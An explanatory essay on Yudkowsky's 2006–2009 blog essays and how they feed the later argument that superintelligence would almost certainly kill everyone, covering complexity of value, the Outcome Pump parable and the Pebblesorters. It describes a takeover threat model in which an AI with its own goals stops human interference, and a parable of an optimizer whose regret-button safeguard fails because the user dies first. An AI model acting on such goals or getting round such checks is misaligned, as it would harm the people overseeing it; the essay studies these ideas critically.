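# The Overcoming Bias and LessWrong essays of 2006–2009 and the later case for near-certain AI doom

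## The blogs, their authors and the argument they fed

Between 2006 and 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published several hundred essays on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Most of them are about how people reason and how they could do it better. A smaller number argue that building a machine far more intelligent than any human would end in catastrophe unless the builders first solved a hard problem about what the machine should want. Yudkowsky later took the bleaker view that building such a machine with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The early essays supplied much of the reasoning and vocabulary for that view, and people still disagree about how much the view depends on them.

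### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog. According to its *About* page, its theme was how to move beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and the further bias of thinking one has already corrected for them. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, a research centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sponsored the blog, but a disclaimer said that neither the institute nor the university endorsed the posts. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists 21 early contributors, including Bostrom, though two people wrote most of the blog.

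One was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He also has degrees in physics and philosophy and, according to the university's *Robin D. Hanson* page, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. This background allowed him to debate technical questions with Yudkowsky, and in late 2008 the two argued at length about how suddenly AI would advance. The other was Yudkowsky, who never attended college. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He first wanted to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, but turned to making it safe once he stopped believing that its intelligence would bring good values.

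From August 2007 to May 2009 Yudkowsky posted daily, to around a quarter of a million page views a month. He suspected that a daily deadline would make him write faster, and in *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his own site, he calls the experiment "a smashing success" (Yudkowsky, 2008). The schedule also shaped his arguments, which he built up over weeks in short posts that rely on earlier ones and often use parables. Anyone who reads only one post can easily misunderstand its purpose.

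Yudkowsky was worried about AI, but he spent two years writing about cognitive bias. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* traces this choice to an earlier mailing list, where he kept meeting people who, in his view, could not reason well enough to discuss AI. He tried to work on AI safety alone, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the reasoning skills first. In a comment under *Penguicon & Blook*, an early 2008 post about turning the blog into a book, he described an "ulterior motive" for the book. He hoped that seven years after publication he could hire researchers who had read it as graduate students, with money from hedge-fund traders who had read it as undergraduates.

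In November 2008 Yudkowsky asked readers of Overcoming Bias what should become of the blog, and many were wary of opening it up. One commenter under *Whither OB* described it as the "Robin and Eliezer show" with occasional guest hosts, and doubted that it would survive without them. In January 2009 Yudkowsky announced a sister site, built from Reddit's source code, where readers would vote posts up or down and editors would promote the best to Overcoming Bias. A test version of LessWrong went up in February, and posting opened to everyone in March. The plan to run the two sites as one publication did not last. Yudkowsky moved his old posts to LessWrong as its initial content, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

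Readers call the whole body of work "the Sequences" because about half of the essays belonged to series of linked posts on one theme, according to LessWrong's *Original Sequences* page. In 2015 MIRI published *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an edited collection of 333 of the essays. In the preface, Yudkowsky mostly lists his own mistakes. He writes that he taught theory and neglected practice, chose grand abstract problems as examples, paid too little attention to action, organized the material badly, and showed too much contempt for ideas he thought stupid. In listing these mistakes, he does not retract anything he had argued about AI.

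### Goals, proxies and Friendly AI

The AI essays borrow their basic picture of an agent from decision theory. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher meaning more preferred. An agent that can't be sure what its actions will lead to can still use one. For each action it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total:

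EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Their theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes can have high utility.

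Suppose a delivery company has a planning program whose utility function counts parcels delivered by evening. One route delivers 100 parcels for certain. Another delivers 120 with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1, an expected total of 108, so the program ranks it higher. A third delivers 109 for certain but requires driving at speed through a school playground, and the program chooses it. The arithmetic is correct, but the function has no term for children, so two outcomes that differ only in what happens to children get the same number.

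The parcel count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company really wants. Other common proxies are exam marks for learning and waiting times for hospital quality. They often work tolerably, partly because the people pursuing them have limited options and some common sense about what the number is for. Many of the essays are about what happens when neither is true. The extreme case is a superintelligence, an AI that far outdoes the best humans at practically every kind of thinking. It would search far more plans than any company could, and would find ones like the playgrounds.

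Friendly AI, with a capital F, was Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence whose goals are good for people. His 2001 technical report, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated friendliness as something to design into the structure of an AI's goals. Even regular readers could misunderstand the word. When Hanson used it in a November 2008 post on when one competitor might come to dominate all the others, Yudkowsky objected that friendliness concerns what a mind ultimately values and how it ends up behaving. An AI more powerful than everything else, he wrote, could be perfectly Friendly if it didn't kill people or tell them what to do. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes the exchange. The problem in these essays was therefore how to give a very powerful AI the right goals, not simply how to keep an AI weak.

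### AI when the essays appeared

A reader in 2008 would have pictured that task differently from most people today. No program of the time could hold an open-ended conversation or do a software engineer's job. The well-known successes were narrow. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, driverless cars had finished a desert course in 2005, and statistical learning was filtering spam and recommending films. Large neural networks were still out of fashion, and their breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012.

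In that period, a person had usually written down whatever goal a program pursued. Deep Blue chose its moves with a scoring function whose components IBM's engineers had specified. Cyc, a project begun in 1984, employed people to enter common-sense knowledge by hand as statements in formal logic. It still had admirers, and one of Hanson's posts in the 2008 debate is titled "I Heart Cyc". It seemed natural to imagine somebody writing out what a superintelligence should want. One reader asked in the comments on the post about the book whether Yudkowsky had a rough plan for when he would start programming an AI.

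The leading AI systems of the 2020s are built differently. Developers train a very large neural network on text and then reward the behaviour they like, without writing a utility function. An argument about what a programmer can put into code therefore doesn't automatically apply to these systems, but it may still hold, since the developers still have to get some goal into the machine.

### The near-certain-doom position and its premises

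Yudkowsky set out the position in "AGI Ruin" (2022) and, with MIRI's president Nate Soares, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. On this view, training selects for good behaviour during training but gives nobody control over the goals the system ends up with. Even without hating anyone, a superintelligence with its own goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people live on, and reason to stop anyone from interfering. It would also be capable enough to win, so the developers could not learn from the failure and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build one until the methods are very different. Yudkowsky was less stark in a 2016 interview with the science journalist Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity,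 Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, where he said that outcomes are "not good by default" but that hard work could make them good.

Seven claims from the early essays bear on the position:

- Values are complex. What people value has no short description, so no brief statement of a goal will capture it.
- Intelligence does not bring good values. A mind can be as capable as you like and still want something worthless to humans.
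- Examples do not convey concepts. A learner that has seen a thousand labelled cases of happiness may pick up some other rule that fits the same thousand cases.
- Intelligence is optimization. It is a power to push the world into outcomes that would be wildly improbable by chance, and nothing in that definition requires the outcomes to be nice.
- There is one attempt, and people are not fit for it. After the first run of a system able to kill everyone, no one can correct a mistake, and human reasoning is too biased to be trusted with a problem like that.
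- Progress will be sudden. An AI that can improve AI may go from modest to overwhelming ability before anyone can respond.
- Value is fragile. Leave out one part of what people care about, optimize hard for the rest, and nearly all the worth of the future may be gone.

The first and last of these are different claims, though they are easy to confuse. A person could accept that values are complex and deny that they are fragile, just as a long novel has no short description but is not ruined by a few missing commas.

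The claims also differ in how directly the case for doom depends on them. Yudkowsky gave Horgan some examples of worlds in which all of MIRI's worry would have been needless. In one, there is no intelligence explosion (the runaway self-improvement behind the claim about sudden progress) and no superintelligence. In another, the tricks engineers develop for controlling weaker AIs keep working pretty well at human level and above, which would remove most of the danger of having only one attempt. In a third, "moral internalism" is true, by which he meant that every sufficiently advanced AI is bound to be nice.

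The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. Yudkowsky explained this rule to Horgan in the same interview, using the example of professional forecasters who broke it in 1982 by rating a Russian invasion of Poland plus a diplomatic rupture as more likely than the rupture alone. Someone who is 95 percent sure of doom purely because of a chain of premises therefore has to be at least 95 percent sure of every premise, while someone who only thinks doom is a serious possibility can be much less sure of each. So it matters which of the seven are premises in the chain and which are only background.

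People still disagree even about what some of the essays claimed. Yudkowsky has added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), complaining that people now cite it as proof that he once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He says the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of those values, roughly the length of the shortest program that would specify them, and that this matters for what an AI has to want, not for what it can understand. If he is right, a critic who refutes the claim about understanding has refuted something he didn't say. But an essay could also be correct and still give no support to the later case for near-certain doom.

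### The main essays

The posts kept their original dates when they moved to the new site, and LessWrong's archive shows how quickly the argument took shape. Its main steps fit into less than fifteen months:

- 13 November 2007: *Thou Art Godshatter*, on how evolution, which selects only for reproductive success, produced creatures that want a thousand other things.
- 24 November 2007: *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, on why no short wish is safe.
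- December 2007: *Fake Utility Functions*, against attempts to reduce morality to a single principle.
- June 2008: *Ghosts in the Machine*, against the hope that an AI will look over its own code and decide to be good.
- 25 and 26 June 2008: *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* and *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, on how different possible minds could be and why no argument would move all of them.
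- 10 August 2008: *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a parable about a species that cares only about heaps of pebbles.
- August 2008: *The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?*, on whether human morality is just one more taste in heaps.
- 24 August 2008: *Magical Categories*, on teaching a machine a concept by example.
- October 2008: *Beyond the Reach of God*, on a universe in which nothing steps in to prevent a final mistake, and *Measuring Optimization Power*, which puts a number on intelligence.
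- November and December 2008: the debate with Hanson, which Hanson opened on 12 November with *Fund UberTool?* and Yudkowsky joined on 18 November with *The Weak Inside View*.
- 29 January 2009: *Value is Fragile*.

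## November 2007: Why no short wish is safe

The claim that values are complex began as a point about biology. Natural selection favors genes by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is how many copies of itself a gene leaves, including copies in relatives. In *Thou Art Godshatter* Yudkowsky asked why a process with a single criterion hadn't produced animals with a single goal. Such an animal would have sex only to reproduce and would give up sweets as soon as they reduced its fitness. A grandmother with this goal would look after her grandchildren, then kill herself once she used more of the family's resources than she contributed.

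An animal that wanted only to have descendants is possible in principle. It wouldn't starve for lack of a separate drive to eat, as people sometimes object, because it would know that starving would prevent it from having descendants. Such animals didn't evolve because brains could learn from rewards for millions of years before they could reason about distant consequences. An animal with one of those earlier brains couldn't work out that eating in autumn would build up the fat it needed to survive the winter and mate in spring, so selection favoured animals that liked the taste of the food. Rewards for building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and finding things out accumulated in the same way.

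When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. That was a small change, far easier for evolution to make than rebuilding the brain with fitness as its goal, and nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. So people use condoms, eat chocolate and listen to Bach, out of motives that Yudkowsky describes as "a thousand shards of desire".

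### Against the one great principle

Three weeks later he used this against people who told him they had found the one goal a superintelligence needs. He had meant to post the argument at the end of October, and joked in *Fake Fake Utility Functions* about how much prerequisite material one little issue had required. The argument appeared on 6 December as *Fake Utility Functions*, in which he partly apologised for having used the word "supergoal" for whatever an AI ultimately steers towards. Some readers had taken the word as an invitation to look for the single rule behind all of ethics.

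One candidate was complexity. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen to a mother's love for her children, the proposer would answer that the relationship is very complex, so a machine built to maximize complexity would encourage it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would have no reason to stop at families. He also thought the answer got the justification backwards. Someone who cared only about complexity would defend love because it adds complexity and would drop it if it turned out to be simple, whereas the proposer defends complexity because it supposedly leads to love, and so must already value love.

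Yudkowsky's article *Complexity of value*, which he last edited in 2016, applies similar reasoning to happiness and freedom. People with slightly more freedom are often slightly happier, so a weak machine that aimed at happiness might well give people more freedom. A very powerful one could manufacture brains and set them to maximum happiness without giving them any freedom. Values that increase together in ordinary life can stop doing so when something strongly optimizes for one of them. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, adventure and a good reputation, and doubts that anyone could fit it into a page of computer code.

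These arguments rule out one-line moralities one at a time, and Yudkowsky concedes that no single demonstration covers them all, so they don't prove that a one-line morality is impossible. One commenter under *Fake Utility Functions* recommended compressing one's own morality into as few explicit values as possible and looking at where the short version fails. The commenter often found that the original morality seemed to be the one that needed changing.

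### The Outcome Pump

Between those two essays, Yudkowsky published *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about what happens when something powerful acts on a short goal. He sorts genies into three kinds: those you can safely tell to do what you should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent.

His example of the dangerous kind is a device with no mind at all, the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Set it to reset until a coin lands heads, flip the coin, and you will see heads. A user can also set a separate chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads brings a 99 percent chance of a reset and tails a 1 percent chance, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100. In general, the final probability of an outcome is proportional to

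P(o) × (1 − r(o))

where P(o) is how likely the outcome was anyway and r(o) is the chance of a reset if it happens. Yudkowsky calls the rule that sets the resets the future function. It plays much the same part as a utility function, since a user who wants as much as possible of something makes resets rarer as the amount goes up.

In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their elderly mother inside. The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph to help the scanners identify the mother's body, and defines the future function by her distance from the centre of the building. The farther away she is, the lower the chance of a reset. The user presses Enter, the gas main explodes, and the mother's shattered body flies into the air. This outcome scores very well on the function because the blast moves her away from the centre.

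The Pump has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically makes a reset almost certain if the user presses it, which is meant to leave only futures the user can live with. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam drops out of the sky. Pressing the button is only a proxy for regret, so the safeguard eliminates nearly all the futures in which a horrified user presses it, but not those in which the user dies first.

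Patching the wish doesn't help much. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky's more careful version also rules out the walls crumbling, which would leave the building without boundaries, and a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire. He thinks such a list never ends, because it leaves out the reasoning that produces each prohibition. People reject a plan to blow up a building with their mother inside because they foresee that the explosion would kill her, not because their brains store a rule against it. Adding prohibitions to the future function records these verdicts one at a time, and there are far too many possible plans to cover.

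Other things matter besides her survival. The user would rather she escaped without being burned or terrified, and would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a stranger. Yudkowsky then considers harder cases, such as sacrificing a convicted murderer or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue to save her. Nobody can tell in advance which of these values will be needed to judge how the Pump fulfills the wish. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

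The original wish sounds safer than it is, he says, because people don't consider plans they would find appalling. Some early biologists expected selection for small groups to produce animals that held back from breeding, because they thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. When experimenters enforced such selection in the laboratory, the animals evolved to eat one another, especially immature females.

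### Are only improbable wishes dangerous?

A later reader objected that this argument goes too far, because only improbable wishes are dangerous. People get out of burning buildings alive far more often than explosions throw them out, so a Pump that only has to get the mother out should nearly always do so through some ordinary rescue.

To test the objection, suppose, with invented numbers, that without the Pump the mother has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a safe rescue and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that an explosion throws her out. Otherwise she stays inside. If the user asks only that she be out, the Pump resets every future in which she is still inside and leaves the others alone. Rescue therefore remains 1,000 times as likely as explosion.

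Suppose the future function gives great distance a million times more weight. The user could arrange this by setting the chance of a reset to 99.9999 percent if the mother is standing safely on the pavement and to zero if she is flying over the rooftops.

| Outcome | Chance without the Pump | Relative weight when she only has to be out | Relative weight when great distance counts a million times more |
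|---|---|---|---|
| Safe rescue | 1 in 1,000 | 1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001 | 1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001 |
| Explosion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 × 1 = 0.000001 | 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 |
| Odds | | 1,000 to 1 for rescue | 1,000 to 1 for explosion |

The objection is right about the plain request but wrong about the request in the story, where more distance always counts for more. Getting the mother out was equally improbable under both requests, but the function in the story rewarded extreme results more steeply. A plain request can still go wrong when the good ways of satisfying it are less likely than the bad ones. If the fire has spread so far that a safe rescue has only a 1 in 10,000,000 chance, even a user who asks only that she be out is 10 times as likely to get the explosion as a safe rescue.

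Using the same numbers, suppose the user manages to press the Regret Button after 999 of every 1,000 explosions. Nearly all of those futures reset, so the explosion's weight falls from 1 to about 0.001, and rescue becomes about as likely as explosion. That is a real improvement, but in almost every explosion that remains, the user never reached the button, and another thousandfold increase in the weight on distance would bring back the old odds.

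Yudkowsky also gave the Pump a limit that happens to protect the user. If a request is too unlikely, the time machine breaks down first. If each run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a breakdown, the plain request would succeed about 100 times for every breakdown, while the steep function would break the machine about ten times for every explosion it produced. A bad goal does less damage in a weak device, which fits Yudkowsky's exception for genies that aren't very powerful.

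Which outcomes are likely here depends on physics, and readers also disagreed about the physics. A slight disturbance among the molecules in a gas-filled building might start an explosion without bringing the fire engine any sooner. It might also have its largest effect in a firefighter's brain, or in the Pump's own sensors, which would then report a rescue that never happened.

A genie may not need an entire human morality to be safe, even if it is very powerful. One early commenter asked how a genie could know the answers to questions the wisher had never considered. Another replied that mistakes usually matter least where the answer is hardest to work out. Someone who wishes for a long life may have no settled preference between 200 years with a 20 percent risk of a painful death and 201 years with a 21 percent risk, and wouldn't mind much if the genie chose wrongly. The same person would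 strongly object to becoming a fungal colony, and a genie could easily guess that. The reply seems right, and it weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion. A safe genie could be wrong about many fine points, but it would still need to know a large number of preferences so obvious that nobody thinks to mention them.

Others wondered why a machine couldn't ask people what they wanted. One commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* wrote that a subordinate usually has a sloppy model of what the boss wants and checks when in doubt. Yudkowsky told a different commenter that verbal instructions would hardly make a powerful AI safe if it didn't already know what people wanted. Asking would let a machine learn what people want without anyone having to write it all down beforehand, but somebody would still have to build the machine to care about the answers.

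### How long is a morality?

Yudkowsky measures the size of a morality by its algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity, because one line of code will print them. The first million digits of pi look patternless, but their complexity is also low, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will print it. The choice of programming language makes little difference for long strings, because a translator of fixed length can convert one language into another.

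For values, the string would record every judgment a person would make about every possible outcome. Yudkowsky reasons in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that some finite message must be enough to generate all these judgments, though not necessarily a short one, because a brain isn't infinitely complicated. In *Fake Utility Functions* he compares hoping for a simple utility function to hoping to compress a large computer file to 10 bits, which can distinguish only 1,024 files.

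Yudkowsky later added a general reason for pessimism. There are 2^8000 strings of 1,000 bytes but fewer than 2^7921 programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in 2^79 can be shortened by even 10 bytes. Yudkowsky claims only "fewer than 1 in 1024", which is very cautious. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to strings picked at random, and human values evolved and weren't picked at random. Many nonrandom things, including DNA, compress well.

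DNA also sets a rough ceiling on how much of human value can be innate. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes 2 bits, so the whole genome takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. People carry two nearly identical copies, and Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* estimates that both together compress to about 4.6 billion bits, or 575 megabytes.

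Yudkowsky had tried to derive a much lower ceiling in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, posted on 4 November 2007. He assumed that every harmful copying error eventually costs one death and that mammals lose about half of each generation to selection. With one error per 100 million bases per generation, selection could then maintain only about 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. But a simulation he wrote to check the argument didn't give the expected result. Wei Dai, a programmer and a regular on the blogs, rewrote it and found that selection could maintain far more, possibly the whole genome, because one death can remove several harmful mutations at once. Yudkowsky added a note telling readers not to cite his calculation, so the larger figure is the one to use.

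The genome doesn't specify everything about a brain, and commenters under *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* disagreed about whether it limits the brain's complexity at all. One pointed out that DNA does nothing without the chemistry that interprets it, which is itself complicated. Another replied that a process for unpacking a short code can't create useful design out of nothing. You would have to try about 2^100 starting codes to get a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to describe. The reply makes it hard to believe that the chemistry supplies detailed innate desires that the genome doesn't specify.

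It doesn't cover what people learn. A commenter on the January 2026 post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argued that even if the brain's innate rewards are simple, they don't limit the size of a person's eventual values, because a lifetime of experience also supplies data. Yudkowsky had accepted something similar in 2007, when he told commenters that the brain's complexity starts to grow once the brain meets the environment. An adult's values come partly from a particular language, family and period of history, none of which is in the genome.

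A stranger difficulty is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. Yudkowsky allows that a tiny program might pick out human value by re-running whole evolutionary histories until one produced a species much like humanity, so the literal complexity of human values could be very small. He sets such programs aside because they would need absurd amounts of computing power and would create and discard billions of intelligent species. He instead defends the claim that there is no reliably knowable and acceptable way to give an AI a short list of preferences and get a good result. This claim is more relevant to engineering, but it is no longer purely mathematical.

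Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, tried to estimate that complexity in this practical sense. He based the low end on how much a competent parent or zookeeper has to learn, and the high end on a hundred thick books on each of a hundred subjects such as medicine and sociology. His estimate was between 100 megabytes and a terabyte, which would fit on a USB stick. Nobody could write that much by hand without mistakes, but a research project could handle it, especially if some mistakes are tolerable.

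His estimate assumes that the AI already has a language model to consult. One commenter thought it was more relevant to ask how much information someone would have to add for a machine that already has a snapshot of the internet. Existing information can greatly reduce the amount that must be added. Asimov Press reports that a person's genome takes under 120 million bits, about 15 megabytes, if the decoder already has another human genome for reference, which is about a fortieth of the size without one.

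### Do messy motives mean complex values?

The early essays relied mostly on thought experiments and evolutionary history. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), a chapter written for the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser and Helm looked for psychological evidence. They also start with a genie, which has unlimited power and enforces a moral theory across the universe completely literally. A genie that maximizes pleasure fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single enjoyable experience, and one that minimizes suffering painlessly kills everyone. A genie that satisfies as many desires as possible could rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

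Muehlhauser and Helm then turn to experiments. In one, researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Very few of the men noticed. Some praised the smile of a woman they had rejected, though the one they had picked looked solemn. In another, researchers showed the command "walk" to the right half of a patient's brain after surgery had separated the two halves. He got up, and when someone asked why, the left half, which controls speech, produced the explanation that he wanted a drink from the fridge. They also cite studies in which the smell of fresh bread, a faint foul odour or a feeling of cleanliness changed people's moral judgments. Later attempts to repeat some experiments of this kind have failed.

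These findings support the view that people can't reliably write down what they want, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to program a goal by hand. They are weaker evidence that human values are complex, since a person could have simple values and still be wrong about them. The brain research that Muehlhauser and Helm review bears more directly on complexity. It suggests that one brain system values actions out of habit and another by thinking ahead, that the brain may add up separate values for many properties of one object, and that the result depends on a shifting reference point, such as what a person already owns or is looking at.

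But they write that the values people should give an AI may be simpler than the ones people have now, since people who knew more and could choose their own desires might, for example, no longer want regular ice cream. They even suggest that the forward-looking system contains a fairly consistent utility function, which habit keeps from showing in behaviour.

Dai had already made this point in 2011. In the discussion of his post *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, he argued that *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why people have many motives but doesn't show that their values would still be complex after long reflection. A person with Tourette syndrome may tend to curse at random without valuing it. People might even prefer to lose their capacity for boredom, which looks like a good candidate for a lasting value.

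One reply was that it would take special evidence to show that human values are simple. Very few possible goals are simple, and brains are full of accidental detail, so expecting that detail to reduce to a simple goal is like expecting the air in a room to arrange itself in a neat grid in one corner. Dai asked why the detail should count as part of what people value. Another reply was that even a pleasure maximizer needs answers to many hard questions, including what counts as pleasure and how to compare infinite worlds, and that utilitarians had made little progress on these in 60 years. That is a good reason not to program a simple-sounding theory into an AI soon, but Dai noted that it applies to nearly any goal and doesn't show that human values are especially complex. His objection to the evolutionary argument still seems sound, because that argument explains where people's many desires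 came from but not how many of them people would keep.

In January 2010 Dai had raised the separate problem that complex values needn't produce a complex future. He imagined an alien with all the values of an ordinary human plus a much stronger wish to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. While the alien can't fulfill that wish, it behaves like anyone else. But if it passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe becomes very simple, even though those values are at least as complex as a human's.

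Dai suspected that humans might be a little like this. Most human desires don't grow with the resources available, and only a few would still be unsatisfied once somebody had a whole galaxy. An AI with only those few desires might deliver nearly everything people want, and its builders might even be able to code them by hand. Dai worried that people would use this argument to excuse their one great principle, and he pointed out that it depends on how values combine. Suppose friendship is worth at most 100 points to someone, however large the universe, while each happy life is worth one point. In a universe with a trillion happy lives, an AI that ignored friendship would lose 100 points out of about a trillion if the two values add together. If they multiply, so that a happy life without friendship is worth nothing, it would lose everything.

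## Summer 2008: Why an intelligent machine need not be good

By the summer of 2008 Yudkowsky had argued at length against giving a machine one great moral principle. He then responded to people who thought they needn't give it any principle, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what is good.

### No ghost in the machine

People who heard about Friendly AI often replied that an AI able to rewrite its own code would delete any constraints its programmers had put there. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, Yudkowsky answers that a program acts only on its code and its inputs, so if it deletes a constraint, something in the original code led it to do so. He argues that anyone who expects otherwise is imagining a ghost inside the machine who reads the instructions and decides whether to follow them.

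Yudkowsky borrows some stories from people who tutored programming students. One student's program printed a shopping bill before calculating it, and the student thought the computer should have reordered the steps because the correct order was logical. A commenter defended the student, noting that some programming languages do work out the order automatically. But they do so only because somebody designed them that way, which supports Yudkowsky's argument.

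He accepts that a program can do things its programmers didn't foresee. Deep Blue played far better chess than the people who wrote it, yet every move followed from their code. His reasoning rules out spontaneous kindness as well as spontaneous rebellion, because either would require a ghost in the machine separate from its code.

### Minds that an argument would not move

Yudkowsky's 25 June post on the design space of minds was meant to weaken the hope that all sufficiently intelligent minds, whatever their code, would find the same moral arguments convincing. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a map of every possible mind. Humans fill a tiny dot on it, since members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much in their basic design. Around the dot are the minds that humans might one day become, and the rest of the map holds all other possible minds. The idea was not new. *The Universe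 of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) credits the philosopher Aaron Sloman with describing such a space in 1984.

Yudkowsky then considered only the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. He argued that a claim that all of them do something has about 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them does it has as many chances to be true. The next day, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he concluded that for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, at least one possible mind doesn't accept it.

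The counting alone doesn't prove this. A huge number of cases makes an exception likely only if each case has some real chance of being one. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers above 2, but none is prime. Many of the trillion-bit descriptions also won't describe a mind. One commenter pointed out that leading AI researchers had once looked for minds among programs built from symbolic logic. The commenter suspected that this space contains none, though it is also enormous.

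Yudkowsky has a better argument from physics. Suppose a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts at the moment the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor. At that same moment, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts. No law of physics prevents this. To convince every possible mind, an argument would somehow have to prevent the man from changing the output. So whether a mind accepts an argument depends on how the mind works as well as on the argument.

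He makes the same point about evidence. Someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A common rule for predicting the next draw starts as if you had already seen one ball of each colour, which puts the chance of red at (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 5/7. Someone who starts as if they had already seen 2 red balls and 14 white ones gets (4 + 2) / (5 + 16), or 2/7, from the same five draws and the same laws of probability. That starting point may be unreasonable, but the draws don't refute it.

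One commenter couldn't see who Yudkowsky was arguing against, since everybody knows that irrational minds exist. The serious claim, on this view, is that some moral arguments would convince any sufficiently *rational* mind, and a mind with a grey man in it just looks broken. This is a good objection, but an AI that rejects an argument for kindness can still predict, plan and build as well as before, whereas one that rejects arithmetic will design bridges that fall down. Bostrom later drew a similar distinction, allowing that full rationality might require some sensitivity to moral reasons, but he thought an agent could lack it and still be extremely good at getting what it wants.

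Another commenter denied that intelligence could be separated from ethics so easily. He argued that ethics helps groups of agents work well together, and that an AI that murdered people would lose the benefit of having them around. Others asked what "benefit" meant for an AI with different goals, and one noted that most species on Earth would gain from human extinction. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to cooperate with them, but only until it could manage without them.

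### The Pebblesorters

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* retells the argument from the point of view of a species as sure of its values as humans are of theirs. The Pebblesorters live to build correct heaps of pebbles, though they can't say what makes a heap correct. They all accept heaps of 23 and 29. An ancient leader proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and later generations scattered it. A war over heaps of 1,957 ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. The reader can work out the rule they haven't found, which is that a correct heap contains a prime number of pebbles. Heaps of 91 and 1,957 are incorrect because 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103.

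When the Pebblesorters are about to build AI, a few of them warn that it might favour heaps of 8. The rest find this absurd, because smarter creatures build better heaps. Fish build none, the Pebblesorters' closest animal relatives build heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9, and advanced civilizations agree about larger and larger heaps. Most Pebblesorters therefore expect a superintelligence to see easily that 8 is wrong, and even expect an AI built by the ancient leader to make heaps of 91 to notice the error and rewrite its goal. The trend is real, but it comes from creatures that already wanted correct heaps and got better at recognizing them. The leader's AI could know that 91 isn't prime and still build heaps of 91.

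A commenter objected that a superintelligence would quickly spot the pattern, so an AI told to build "correct" heaps would never build a heap of 8. That seems right if its makers can get it to want what they mean by "correct", but this is a separate problem from getting it to understand what they mean.

Four days after the parable, in his post on the bedrock of morality, Yudkowsky denied that he was a moral relativist. He argued that when Pebblesorters call a heap "right", they mean something different by the word, which he writes as "p-right". Humans and Pebblesorters could agree about everything that is right and everything that is p-right, and still act as they did before. He thinks humans really are better, because they care about sentient lives, and he accepts that Pebblesorters are p-better. Some readers answered that a Pebblesorter could make the same speech with the words swapped,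 and that his position was just relativism. The argument about AI does not depend on who is right about this. One commenter on the parable thought morality might well have an objective basis, but agreed that nobody should assume a superintelligence would act on it.

### From possible minds to likely ones

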